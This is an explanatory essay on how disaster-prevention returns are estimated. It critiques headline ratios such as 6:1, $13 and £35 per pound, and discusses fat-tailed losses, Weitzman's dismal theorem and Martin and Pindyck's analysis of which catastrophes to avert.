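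The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) attributes 37% of the benefits to property, or $2.12 for each dollar spent, and 43% to preventing deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The researchers expected the grants to prevent 600 deaths, 4,000 cases of post-traumatic stress and a million injuries, perhaps nine in ten of which would not need hospital treatment. They valued the injuries in total at about ten times as much as the deaths. At that ratio, the injuries account for roughly $62 billion of the benefits, slightly more than all the property.

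The researchers discounted money at 2.2% a year, roughly the cost of borrowing, but did not discount deaths and injuries. Raising the rate to 7% cuts the return on flood grants from 7 to 3, but the return on wind grants stays at about 5 because nearly 90% of their benefits come from preventing deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress.

We can estimate what difference this makes by supposing that the deaths and injuries would be spread evenly over the 75 years:

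| Discount rate | Published return on all grants | Return if deaths and injuries are discounted too |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| 3% | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 7% | 3.7 | 1.7 |

The researchers' choice not to discount lives has some merit. People will probably be richer in 50 years and willing to pay more for safety, which offsets some of the discounting. But a government that discounts money and not lives will always calculate that it can do better by investing its money now and protecting people later, and it will reach the same conclusion every year. Some discounting of lives seems right, so 4 or 5 to 1 is a fairer estimate from the same evidence at the lower discount rates.

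The assumed lifetime also affects the return. In 2005 the institute found a return of 4 to 1 for an earlier set of grants, assuming a lifetime of 50 years. The newer study assumed 75 years, and using 50 instead would lower its return from 5.8 to about 4.4. The rise from 4 to 6 may therefore be due more to the longer assumed lifetime than to better projects, though the newer study also covered more programmes and counted more kinds of loss.

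The researchers thought it unnecessary to test how sensitive the grants figure was to their other assumptions, partly because the 2005 study had reached a similar result. They did run such tests on stronger construction for new buildings in hurricane-prone areas, where changing the design wind speed by 5 miles an hour moved the return from 5.3 to either 3.5 or 8.0.

In an earlier edition of *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018), the National Institute of Building Sciences complained that people had used the old 4 to 1 figure to justify every kind of mitigation, although it covered only a narrow set of grants. To discourage this, the institute published separate figures for different kinds of work, including 11 to 1 for modern building codes and 4 to 1 for utilities and transport. People have nevertheless used the newer 6 to 1 figure just as broadly.

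### Four to one for the world

A figure of about 4 to 1 also circulates as a world average. It comes from a review of 52 cost-benefit analyses, written partly as background for a British government study of future disasters. The review left out 13 analyses that did not weight losses by their probability, since these tend to exaggerate the benefits. (Some studies of that kind report returns of more than 1,000 to 1.) The other 39 had an average return of 3.7:

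| Hazard | Average return |
|---|---|
| Floods | 4.6 |
| Earthquakes | 3.0 |
| Wind | 2.6 |
| Drought | 2.2 |
| Landslides and avalanches | 1.5 |

This is a simple average, so a scheme for a few houses counts as much as one for a whole river. The analyses used different discount rates and different lists of benefits, and their estimates ranged from nearly zero to 50. Only a few studies covered each hazard other than floods.

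Returns also vary widely within one place, which an average doesn't show. One estimate for St Lucia, in the Caribbean, put the return on strengthening houses against wind at 0.25 at most. A more detailed study found returns of up to 2.7 for particular houses in exposed spots. Both could be right, since a measure that loses money across a whole island can still be a good investment on its windward shore.

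Even a single project can have a wide range of possible returns. *Earthquake Vulnerability Reduction Program in Colombia* (Ghesquiere and colleagues, 2006) simulated a building-strengthening programme under many possible futures. The work cost more than it saved in 68% of them, and saved at least ten times its cost in about 10%. An official who approved such a programme would probably see it lose money, even if its average return were excellent.

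UNDRR's *What disasters really cost and why building resilience is worth it* (2025), a chapter of the UN's Global Assessment Report, says that the benefits of investing in resilience are clear and that current investment is far from sufficient. This is reasonable as a statement about the average project, but it doesn't help in choosing between the island-wide scheme and the one for the windward shore.

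### Thirteen, then thirty-three

The higher American figures come from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and Allstate, an insurer. In 2024 they modelled 25 disasters that each did between $1 billion and $130 billion of damage. The Chamber's *New Report Finds Investing in Resilience Saves Jobs and Incomes* (2024) says that every dollar of preparation saved $13 in damage, cleanup and lost economic activity.

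The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Preparedness Payoff* assumed nearly half of its $13 return before any modelling. It took as an "accepted ratio" that a dollar of preparation cuts damage and cleanup by $6, and the other $7 is for the wider economy. The $6 appears to come from the federal grants study. If so, most of it is avoided injuries, deaths and other losses rather than damage and cleanup. It also already includes business interruption, so adding the effect on the local economy counts some losses twice.

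The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Beyond the Payoff* (2025) raised the headline return to "up to $33" per dollar. The average across five kinds of disaster was $22.60. Only drought had a return above $30, and the return for hurricanes was $7.84.

In the hurricane scenario, a $100 billion storm strikes in 2035. If communities spend an extra $8.3 billion beforehand, the damage falls by half, which saves $50 billion. That is almost exactly $6 for each dollar spent, so the old ratio again seems to be an assumption. The extra spending also prevents $10.8 billion in lost local output, which adds $1.30 per dollar. The total is about $7.30, the Chamber's figure for the cost of staying at today's level of spending. The $7.84 figure comes from comparing the high spending with a cut.

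The tornado scenario is harder to believe. If communities cut their spending by $1 million over ten years, a single tornado causes $360 million more in lost output and 2,300 more lost jobs. No plausible defence is that effective, so the result must come from how much extra damage the modellers assumed the cut would cause.

Lost output is also a poor measure of what a country loses. When a hotel closes, its staff have less to spend in local shops, and economists use a *multiplier* to add up these further rounds of lost business. These losses are real for the town, but some of the hotel's guests will stay somewhere else and some of the staff will find work in another county, so other places gain part of what the town loses. And because the price of a hotel reflects the income it is expected to earn, adding the full value of the building to its lost income counts some of the loss twice.

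A bigger problem is that the Chamber treats every one of these disasters as certain to happen. Its figures give the saving if the storm comes in 2035. To get the expected return on the money, we have to multiply that saving by the chance that the storm comes.

### Thirty-five pounds for every pound

The British figure has the same weakness, though the National Consortium for Societal Resilience is open about it. Its *Assessing the public value of societal resilience to disruption* estimates that £1 spent on preparing society for disruptions generates £35.12 of public value. The consortium worked for 18 months in Cumbria, a rural county in northwest England, and consulted 90 people, including residents of affected areas and emergency planners.

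It used these consultations to list 24 kinds of spending, such as household insurance, home improvements and equipment for volunteers, and 50 kinds of saving, such as less need for emergency accommodation. The method, called *social return on investment*, puts a money value on as many of the effects as possible and divides the total by the spending. The resulting ratio depends heavily on whether the people consulted can judge how much worse things would have been without the preparations.

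The £35.12 assumes a disruption every five years. As Holderness (2026), in *Why it pays to invest in societal resilience*, explains, the value falls as disruptions become less frequent. If the savings per disruption and the spending stay the same, the return falls in proportion:

| One disruption every | Return on £1 |
|---|---|
| 5 years | £35.12 |
| 50 years | £3.51 |
| 100 years | £1.76 |
| 176 years | £1.00 |
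| 500 years | £0.35 |

For an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 500, the preparations return only about a third of the money spent on them. To break even against such an event alone, they would have to save about 2.8 times as much as they do in the disruption the consortium modelled. They might, because a rarer disruption would usually be bigger, with more to save. But insurance excesses and volunteers' equipment matter most in a flood that doesn't destroy the town, and a disaster that hits every household at once may overwhelm the volunteers.

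The consortium also applied its average to particular kinds of spending. Wired-Gov's *Assessing the Public Value of Societal Resilience to Disruption* (2026) reports that £5,000 for community groups brings £176,000 of public value, and that £50,000 of government staff time saves society £1.75 million. Both values are the spending multiplied by about 35. That average is for the whole package of 24 investments, and there is no reason to expect each one to return that much. The value of a coordinator, for example, could fall from far more than 35 times the salary for a county's first to almost nothing for its tenth.

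### Why the average project looks so good

The projects that governments fund and researchers study aren't a random sample. FEMA, the disaster agency behind many of the American grants, funds only projects that it expects to save at least as much as they cost, which partly explains why the average return is well above 1. The grants also went mainly to the riskiest buildings. If the government spent ten times as much, it would have to protect safer buildings too, and each dollar would save less.

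The institute's own work on new houses shows that the average return can be far higher than the return on the last dollar spent. To decide how high to build houses on river floodplains, its researchers kept adding height as long as the extra protection was worth more than it cost. By that test, builders could often raise houses to 5 feet above the level of the 100-year flood, instead of the 1 foot that the code requires. Building a year's worth of new houses this way would cost $900 million and save $4.2 billion, a return of nearly 5 to 1. But because the researchers stopped only when extra height was about to lose money, the last step may return barely more than a dollar per dollar. The 5 to 1 average therefore doesn't show that raising houses another 5 feet would be worth the cost.

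Selection also affects which analyses exist. Lynch's *Economic Evidence for Proactive Management of Extreme Weather Disaster Risks* (2026), the most recent survey of them, covers studies published between January 2015 and May 2025. Of the 32 that assessed whether a measure was worth its cost, the conclusions were favourable in 15, mixed or conditional in 15, unfavourable in one and unclear in one.

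One clear failure in 32 is suspiciously few. Perhaps nearly all measures against extreme weather are worthwhile, but people are also more likely to analyse a promising project, and to publish the result if it is encouraging. The 15 mixed results are more informative. Lynch found that conclusions often depended on the site, the design, the discount rate, the number of years covered and the kinds of benefit included. The studies differed too much to average, and most concerned floods. The survey also covered 23 studies, two of them among the 32, that asked people what they would pay for protection, and all 23 found some demand. This shows that people want to be safer, but not whether a particular measure would make them safer at a reasonable price.

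Sometimes a project looks good because nobody has counted all the costs. Kull and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic cost-benefit analysis of disaster risk management in a development context*, went back over the embankments on the Rohini river in northern India. Using the official costs, they found a return of 4.6 at a discount rate of 10%. Then they corrected the inputs one after another:

| What the calculation includes | Return |
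|---|---|
| Official costs and standard engineering assumptions | 4.6 |
| Realistic compensation for land | About 2.3 |
| Poor maintenance and the failures it causes | 1.6 |
| Harm done by the embankments, such as waterlogged fields | 1.0 |

At 1.0, with so many uncertain inputs, they could not say whether the embankments had been worth building.

### Benefits that arrive without a disaster

Tanner, Surminski and colleagues (2015), in *The Triple Dividend of Resilience*, argue that appraisals undervalue defences by leaving out their other uses, such as a flood embankment that carries a road or a cyclone shelter that is a school for the rest of the year. They divide the benefits into three "dividends": the losses avoided when disaster strikes, the investment people make because they feel safer, such as a farmer buying better equipment, and any other use of the defence.

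The second and third dividends accrue even if no disaster occurs, so they matter most for defences against very rare events. In the Mexican state of Tabasco, flood defences returned 4 to 1 on avoided losses alone, and were credited with saving $3 billion in the floods of 2010. But a defence that prevents very little damage in an average year may pass a cost-benefit test only if its other benefits are counted.

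Those other uses should count only if the defence is a sensible way to get them. If a community wants a school, the cost of a defence that doubles as one should be compared with the cost of an ordinary school. *Mitigation Saves* (2020), from the National Institute of Building Sciences, handles this well. Tornado shelters that double as school gyms or cafeterias return about 8 to 1, against 4.25 to 1 for shelters in private homes, because it counts only the extra cost of making the gym or cafeteria strong enough.

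The marginal return on the extra height of the town's wall includes only benefits that the low wall couldn't provide. Counting a riverside path worth $200,000 a year would make the extra height break even at a 3% discount rate, but the low wall could carry the same path.

When people build behind a new wall because they feel safer, Tanner and colleagues count the investment as a benefit, the second dividend. Gilbert White would have counted the same building as part of the levee effect, because it leaves more property for a larger flood to destroy. A full appraisal needs to include both the benefit and the added flood losses.

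### Errors in the other direction

Published returns can also be too low, because many analysts leave out deaths. In *Probabilistic benefit-cost analysis for earthquake damage mitigation*, Smyth and colleagues (2004) studied bracing an apartment building in Istanbul against earthquakes. The bracing never paid for itself when they counted only property damage, however many years they allowed. When they also counted deaths, at only $400,000 each, it paid for itself over any period longer than about ten years.

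Long-run harm is harder to count. After a severe disaster, some children miss months of school, some families never come back, and farmers sell animals or tools they needed to earn a living. Most of the analyses behind the world average of 4 to 1 left out indirect losses like these. The American grants study included some of them but listed many others that could not be valued, including damaged ecosystems, broken friendships and the loss of a community's way of life.

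Analysts can also miss losses above the design level. A model that stops at the 500-year flood leaves out any damage a defence prevents in larger floods, and those floods could account for much of the expected damage when losses have a fat tail. Analysts would overstate the savings, however, if they assumed that a wall built for the 500-year flood also stops the 2,000-year flood.

These omissions don't predictably offset the exaggerations. Counting deaths matters most where buildings collapse on people, as in Istanbul, while counting land and maintenance matters most for long embankments, as on the Rohini.

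### What voters reward

Measuring savings would be better than modelling them. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tried to do this in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*. They compared federal spending on preparedness in American counties with later disaster damage there, and estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage.

Their figure is closer to a marginal return than the others because they looked at how damage changed with spending. It is also far higher than the $2.12 of property saved per dollar of grants in the institute's model. It may be too high, because a lot of American preparedness money goes to places that have just had a disaster. Such places would usually suffer less damage in the next few years anyway, since terrible years are rare, and it is easy to attribute that improvement to the spending. Damage figures also depend heavily on a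 few huge disasters, and the study covers elections only up to 2004, the year before Hurricane Katrina.

Healy and Malhotra compared the same spending records with presidential election results. Their main finding was that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for preparedness. Relief gives people money when they badly need it, but when preparedness keeps a house from flooding, few of the people living there will know which official to thank. Healy and Malhotra concluded that politicians therefore spend too little on preparedness.

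If they are right, many cheap and effective projects remain undone, which would help explain the high average returns. Governments that had already built everything worth building would find only projects that barely paid for themselves. Politicians have even less incentive to fund a defence against a 1-in-1,000-year flood, since they will almost certainly have left office before anyone needs it.

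In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled $882 million of federal grants for disaster defences, as Nibbelin reports in *Resilience Investment Payoffs Outpace Future Costs More Than 30 Times*. A federal judge ruled in December 2025 that ending the programme was unlawful, and FEMA reinstated it in 2026. At a return of six to one, the cancellation would have cost the country $5.3 billion in future losses. That estimate holds only if the cancelled projects would have returned about as much per dollar as the average grant of previous decades, and if we ignore the 7% discount rate that the White House now prescribes.

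### Converting a ratio for a rarer disaster

An official who wants to use one of these figures for a disaster larger than any on record has to put the probability back in. At a discount rate of 3%, $1 a year for ever is worth about $33 today. A defence that lasts indefinitely therefore returns 33 times the yearly chance of the disaster, multiplied by what each dollar saves when the disaster comes. The Chamber's two figures, which assume that the disaster happens, convert like this:

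| Yearly chance of the disaster | Saving per $1 needed to break even | Return if $1 saves $7.30 in the disaster | Return if $1 saves $33 in the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $0.30 | $24.33 | $110.00 |
| 1 in 100 | $3 | $2.43 | $11.00 |
| 1 in 500 | $15 | $0.49 | $2.20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $30 | $0.24 | $1.10 |

Even at $33 saved per dollar spent, the Chamber's highest figure, a defence would barely pay for itself against a 1-in-1,000-year disaster. These returns exclude savings in smaller disasters, which would be most of the benefit of ordinary preparations.

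The figures for American grants and for the world already include probabilities, but only those of the floods and storms that the projects were built for. They are good evidence that raising houses on a floodplain or strengthening a school is often worth the money. Parts of the calculations can also be reused, such as the cost of raising a house or the share of damage that shutters prevent. The return itself can't be applied to making a wall higher, because the extra metre has its own cost and stops only the floods that the lower wall wouldn't.

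That return could be higher or lower than the published average. Disasters that are ten times as costly but ten times rarer add the same amount to expected annual damage as the smaller ones. For tornadoes in the United States, Jo and Ko's figures imply that ten times the damage is only about three times rarer, so the larger disasters add more. A defence that stopped the same share of these larger disasters at the same cost would return about three times as much as one against the smaller disasters. If the pattern continued indefinitely, each further tenfold increase in damage would add more to the expected loss than the one before.

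## Does cost-benefit analysis break down when the possible loss is enormous?

If the pattern in Jo and Ko's tornado figures continued without limit, the average loss would be infinite. That would seem to justify paying any price for protection, so the calculation needs some correction.

Very large losses cause trouble for cost-benefit analysis in three ways. The average loss can depend on the worst case the analyst allows for. A loss that leaves people poor does more harm than its money value suggests. And a defence that costs a noticeable share of national income changes what other defences are worth.

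### An average that depends on the worst case

No disaster can destroy more than there is to destroy, so an analyst can make the average finite by capping the loss. Suppose a disaster does at least *m* of damage, and the chance that it does more than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*α*, where *α* is the exponent of the power law. If losses stop at a cap of *M*, the average loss per disaster is

*m* × (1 + ln(*M*/*m*)) when *α* = 1

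*m* + *m* × ((*M*/*m*)^(1−*α*) − 1) / (1 − *α*) for any other *α*

Both formulas measure the area under the curve of loss against probability, as the town did for its expected annual damage. The difference is that they give the average per disaster instead of per year. With a minimum loss of $1 billion, they give:

| Exponent | Capped at $1 trillion | Capped at $100 trillion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
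| 2 | $2.0bn | $2.0bn | $2bn |
| 1.2 | $4.7bn | $5.5bn | $6bn |
| 1 | $7.9bn | $12.5bn | Infinite |
| 0.5 | $62bn | $631bn | Infinite |

Jo and Ko's tornado figures correspond to an exponent of about 1 for deaths and injuries and 0.5 for damage to property and crops. With an exponent of 0.5, raising the cap a hundredfold makes the average loss ten times as large. Collecting more records doesn't help much, because the largest loss is typically about 10,000 times the minimum among 100 disasters and about a million times the minimum among 1,000. The average recorded loss therefore keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the number of disasters recorded.

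Jo and Ko concluded that standard cost-benefit analysis would be unreliable for deciding how much to spend on disaster prevention. This is too sweeping, because the most that a single town can lose is usually known. Van Dantzig capped the loss at *D*, the value of everything behind the dike. Even with an exponent of 0.5, underestimating the value of a town's property by a fifth would lower the estimate of expected loss by only about a tenth.

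The cap also matters less for a defence built to withstand disasters only up to a certain size. Suppose a defence prevents all the damage in disasters of up to $100 billion and none in larger ones. With an exponent of 0.5, it saves an average of $9 billion per disaster, whether the cap is $1 trillion or $100 trillion. The climate economist William Nordhaus made a similar point about asteroids in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He argued that if no policy can stop the very largest asteroids, they have no bearing on which policy to choose. But a measure that reduces every loss by a tenth saves an average of $6 billion per disaster with the lower cap and $63 billion with the higher one. The problem is therefore most serious for measures such as vaccines and food reserves, if they are supposed to do more good in worse disasters.

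An analyst can test whether a decision depends on the cap by repeating the calculation with rarer and rarer events. Nordhaus gives the example of a rule about how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planning for the 100-year earthquake might give a distance of 100 m. If adding the 1,000-year and 10,000-year earthquakes hardly changes that, the planners can stop. If the distance rises to 200 m, then 400 m, then 1,000 m, with no sign of levelling off, the analysis can't identify a best distance.

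### Losses that leave people poor

So far a dollar has counted the same whoever loses it. But losing $10,000 does more harm to someone with $12,000 than to someone with a million. Economists describe this with *relative risk aversion*, written η, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. In the usual formula, a person who consumes *C* has a welfare, or utility, of

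*C*^(1−η) / (1 − η)

and one more dollar is worth *C*^(−η) to them. (When η is exactly 1, economists use the logarithm of *C* for welfare.) With η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of it. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, report that studies in finance and macroeconomics put η between 2 and 5, or even higher.

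This can make people willing to pay far more than their average loss to avoid a risk. With η = 2, welfare is −1/*C*. Someone who consumes 1 and has a 1% chance of losing half of it has an average welfare of 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−2), or −1.01. Giving up 0.99% of consumption for certain would leave them equally well off, so that is their *willingness to pay*, the most they would give up to remove the risk. It is about twice the average loss of 0.5%. The gap widens quickly for larger losses:

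| Share of consumption lost, with a 1% chance | Average loss | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.99% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 55% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 50% | 95% |

The correction is usually small for a flood in one town. If a country that consumes $1 trillion a year shares a loss of $1 billion, everyone gives up 0.1%, and preventing the flood is worth about 0.1% more than the expected damage when η is 2. If the townspeople bore the loss alone and it took half of their consumption, preventing it would be worth about twice the expected damage. The extra height on the town's wall would then return about 1.67 times its cost instead of 0.83. Kind's premium for Dutch floods rose for the same reason when households bore more of the loss.

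No outsider can compensate the whole world for a global catastrophe, so the lower rows of the table matter much more in that case. Those rows also depend heavily on η, which economists can't measure precisely.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens when there is no limit to how poor people could become and nobody knows the probabilities. Using climate change as his example, he measured the stakes by how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now.

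If today's consumption is 1 and future consumption is *C*, with logarithm *y*, the extra unit will be worth *C*^(−η), or e^(−η*y*). Its value today is the average of e^(−η*y*) over all possible futures, multiplied by a factor for people's impatience.

Suppose first that *y* follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that we know its mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*. The average is then

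e^(−η*μ* + η²*s*²/2)

which is finite. Terrible futures are possible, but the bell curve makes them so improbable that they add very little.

In practice we have to estimate *s* from a limited number of observations. A slightly larger *s* would make the terrible futures far more likely, so we have to consider every value of *s* consistent with the data and weight each by its plausibility. Averaging the bell curves with these weights gives *Student's t* distribution, which has a power-law tail in *y*. More data make the tail thinner, but it remains a power law with any finite amount of data.

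The value of the extra unit grows exponentially as *y* falls, but under a power law the probability shrinks too slowly to offset that. With η = 2 and a Student's t distribution based on 11 observations, centred on zero with a scale of 1, moving *y* from −10 to −11 makes the extra unit 7.4 times as valuable but the outcome only 2.6 times less likely. The outcome's contribution to the average therefore nearly triples, and later steps increase it by even more. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same step would make the outcome about 36,000 times less likely.

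The average is therefore infinite, and it would be infinite for any η above zero.

When *y* is −10, consumption is about 1/22,000 of today's. Nobody could live on that, so Weitzman added a minimum level of consumption below which people die. He derived it from the value of a statistical life. If that value is *V* times a person's consumption, the minimum is

(1 + *V* × (η − 1))^(−1/(η − 1))

With η = 2, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if *V* is 100, and about 0.1% if *V* is 1,000. Weitzman thought *V* was roughly 100 for one person, but would presumably be much higher for civilisation or life on Earth. His *dismal theorem* is that the value of the extra unit grows without limit as *V* does.

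The choice of *V* can determine the result. An extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much to someone at the 1% minimum as it is to us, and about a million times as much to someone at the 0.1% minimum. If the chance of ending up at the minimum were 1 in 100,000 in both cases, that outcome would add 0.1 to the average with the 1% minimum and 10 with the 0.1% minimum. Adding 0.1 is a modest correction, but adding 10 would probably outweigh everything else in the calculation, including the discount rate.

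### Does the theorem apply to real decisions?

Several economists objected to the theorem. Millner (2013), in *On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks*, sorted their objections into three kinds: the theorem may be irrelevant to choosing a policy, the tails may not be fat, and the formula for welfare may be wrong. Millner accepted that the first two kinds were formally valid.

The theorem puts a value on a guaranteed unit of future consumption, and Nordhaus pointed out that it contains no policies. To choose a policy, we need to know how much it changes the chance of disaster. If the expected loss is infinite both with and without the policy, we can't use it to compare the two options.

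Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail isn't enough to produce an infinite result. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction *c* of its normal level is proportional to *c*^*a*. Each tenfold fall in consumption becomes 10^*a* times rarer and makes an extra dollar 10^η times as valuable. The average stays finite if *a* is greater than η. (Weitzman's result was stronger because he put the power law on the logarithm of consumption, which allows far deeper falls.)

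To estimate *a*, Nordhaus looked at changes in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, mostly because of wars and swings in commodity prices. His estimate of *a* was about 4.2 for all these declines but only 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, with a standard error of at least 0.75. Taking 3 as a round figure, he concluded that the average would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considered higher than normal risk aversion.

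That threshold should be 3, because his formula uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the exponent he measured. With η = 2, Weitzman's choice, the average is still finite on all of these estimates. With η = 3, which is well within the usual range, it would be infinite if the exponent for the deepest falls were right. The evidence is therefore less reassuring than Nordhaus thought, and it comes from single countries, most of which could trade with neighbours or receive aid. It is more reassuring about local disasters. Of 25 of the largest natural disasters in the period, only one, in Iran, coincided with one of the largest economic collapses, and the revolution there was the likelier cause.

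They also disagreed about how fat the tail was for climate change. Weitzman averaged the results of 22 studies and took them to mean that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air had a 5% chance of warming the planet by more than 7°C. Nordhaus objected to averaging the studies' margins of error. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their margins gives a range more than 15 times too wide, because the large study should count for almost everything. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that most climate scientists regarded the studies as different models of the climate, and not as samples from a single one. (In 2021 the UN's climate panel put the very likely range at 2°C to 5°C.)

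Nordhaus used evidence from ancient ice to argue that the warming could not exceed about 12°C, which would rule out an infinite result. But a limit on warming would not limit the harm because, as Weitzman had already argued, nobody knew how much damage such temperatures would do.

The objection to the welfare formula is the most convincing. Nordhaus observed that if welfare falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the odds of impact are 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should.

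Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, proposed a limit on how valuable an extra dollar can become. The average is then finite however fat the tail is, and a thin-tailed risk can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Compare two simplified risks, with η = 2:

| | Small chance of ruin | Larger chance of a bad loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing 50% of consumption | 2% | 10% |
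| Chance of losing 99.9% | 0.1% | None |
| Average value of an extra dollar, no limit | $1,001 | $1.30 |
| Average value, limited to $100 | $1.16 | $1.30 |
| Average value, limited to $10,000 | $11.06 | $1.30 |

Pindyck's limit removes the infinity, but someone still has to choose the limit, and that choice can change which risk matters more. With a limit of $100, the larger chance of a bad loss is the more urgent problem, while with a limit of $10,000 the small chance of ruin is again far more important.

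Weitzman agreed with his critics that the infinity was easy to remove, by changing the welfare formula or cutting off the tail. His main reply was that this left a very large number that depended on exactly how the economist had removed the infinity. He accepted that this didn't matter for the overwhelming majority of real cost-benefit analyses, because the possible losses were limited. For the few exceptions, such as climate change, he wanted economists to try many assumptions, accept any conclusion that held under all of them, and admit when none did. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he cared far more about these basic ideas than about the theorem's mathematical form.

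Nordhaus suggested that society could wait, learn how bad the problem was and then change course. This works well for a town, which can raise its wall later if the river proves more dangerous than expected. It works less well for climate change because, by Weitzman's rough figures, about 35% of any carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years, and about 20% after 1,000.

The infinity is not much cause for concern, because it comes from applying a convenient formula to levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive. But the minimum level of consumption an analyst assumes can still decide the answer. One practical response is to start with a mild worst case. If a defence is worth its cost when the worst possible outcome is a 90% fall in consumption, allowing for something worse will usually strengthen the case for it. If it is worth its cost only when the worst outcome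 is a 99.9% fall, the result depends on the analyst's choice of minimum.

Even a limit on each person's welfare may not keep cost-benefit analysis from breaking down. Millner showed that some ways of combining individual welfare make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when it isn't for any individual. He also thought the usual formulas were poorly suited to catastrophes that change the size of the population, and proposed an alternative that gives catastrophes less weight. A later section discusses how much weight to give a tiny chance of a vast moral loss.

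### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

According to Pindyck, without a limit, the argument implies that we should give up nearly all of GDP to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Someone could make the same case for preventing pandemics or nuclear war, but we can't give up nearly all of GDP for each of them.

Martin and Pindyck showed that a milder version of this conflict arises even when every figure is finite. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly strike at a known future date unless someone averts them. Consumption would otherwise be 1 both now and later, and each catastrophe would halve it. With no discounting and η equal to 2, total welfare is −1/*C* now plus −1/*C* later, where *C* is consumption.

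If there were only one catastrophe, welfare would be −1 − 2 = −3 if society did nothing. If society averted it by giving up a share *w* of consumption in both periods, welfare would be −2/(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is 0.33, so society would give up as much as a third of its consumption to avert the catastrophe.

If society does nothing about two catastrophes, it will have a quarter of its consumption left later, and welfare is −1 − 4, or −5. Averting one of them gives −3/(1 − *w*), so society would pay up to 0.40 of its consumption to do so. It would pay more than for a lone catastrophe because the other one will make everyone poorer, and poorer people value what they have left more highly. Averting both gives −2/(1 − *w*), so society would pay up to 0.60. That is less than twice 0.40 because each sacrifice makes the next one more painful.

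Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of whatever consumption remains. Each is worth 0.40 and costs 0.35, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve both. But the best choice is to avert exactly one:

| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

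Once society has averted one catastrophe, averting the other is worth only 0.33, which is less than it costs. It makes no difference which one society averts. If each project instead cost 35% of the original consumption, averting both would leave consumption of only 0.30, and welfare would be −6.67, worse than doing nothing.

Martin and Pindyck then built a fuller model, in which catastrophes arrive at random and can recur. If *w* is society's willingness to pay to avert a catastrophe and *τ* is the share of consumption it would cost, they define

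*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−η) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1−η) − 1

These measure the benefit and the cost in terms of welfare. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) / (the product of all the (1 + *K*)s)

Benefits add, while costs multiply. This can make it a mistake to start with the best project and work down the list. Suppose a large catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33% to avert, and two smaller ones are each worth 37.5% and cost 20%. With η = 2, the scores are:

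| Catastrophes averted | Score |
|---|---|
| One smaller | 1.28 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| The large one and one smaller | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 1.41 |

If society could avert only one disaster, it should choose the large one. But the best plan overall is to avert both smaller disasters and accept the risk of the large one.

The same thing happens with many small catastrophes. If averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert about 17 of them when η is 2 and only about 6 when η is 4, however many there are. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2014), an earlier version of the paper, explains that there has to be some limit because averting every catastrophe on a very long list would reduce consumption almost to zero.

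### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck tried their method on seven real threats. They converted deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption, counting the death of 1% of the population as a fall of about 5%:

| Threat | Expected events per year | Average fall in consumption | Cost of averting it | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pandemic | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
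| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Every threat passes the ordinary test at both values of η. But with η = 2, society should avert only five of them, leaving out earthquakes and the climate catastrophe. With η = 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. A higher η gives much more weight to rare, severe losses, so averting the climate catastrophe goes from being worth about as much as averting bioterrorism to more than twice as much.

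On these inputs, the ordinary cost-benefit test is somewhat inaccurate but does not break down. The test recommends averting all seven disasters, which with η = 2 does as much good as permanently raising consumption by 27.3%. Averting only the best five is equivalent to a rise of 28.5%. With η = 4, the figures are about 48% and 51%. Following the test therefore wastes the equivalent of 1% or 2% of consumption, which is an enormous sum worldwide but small compared with the gain from acting at all.

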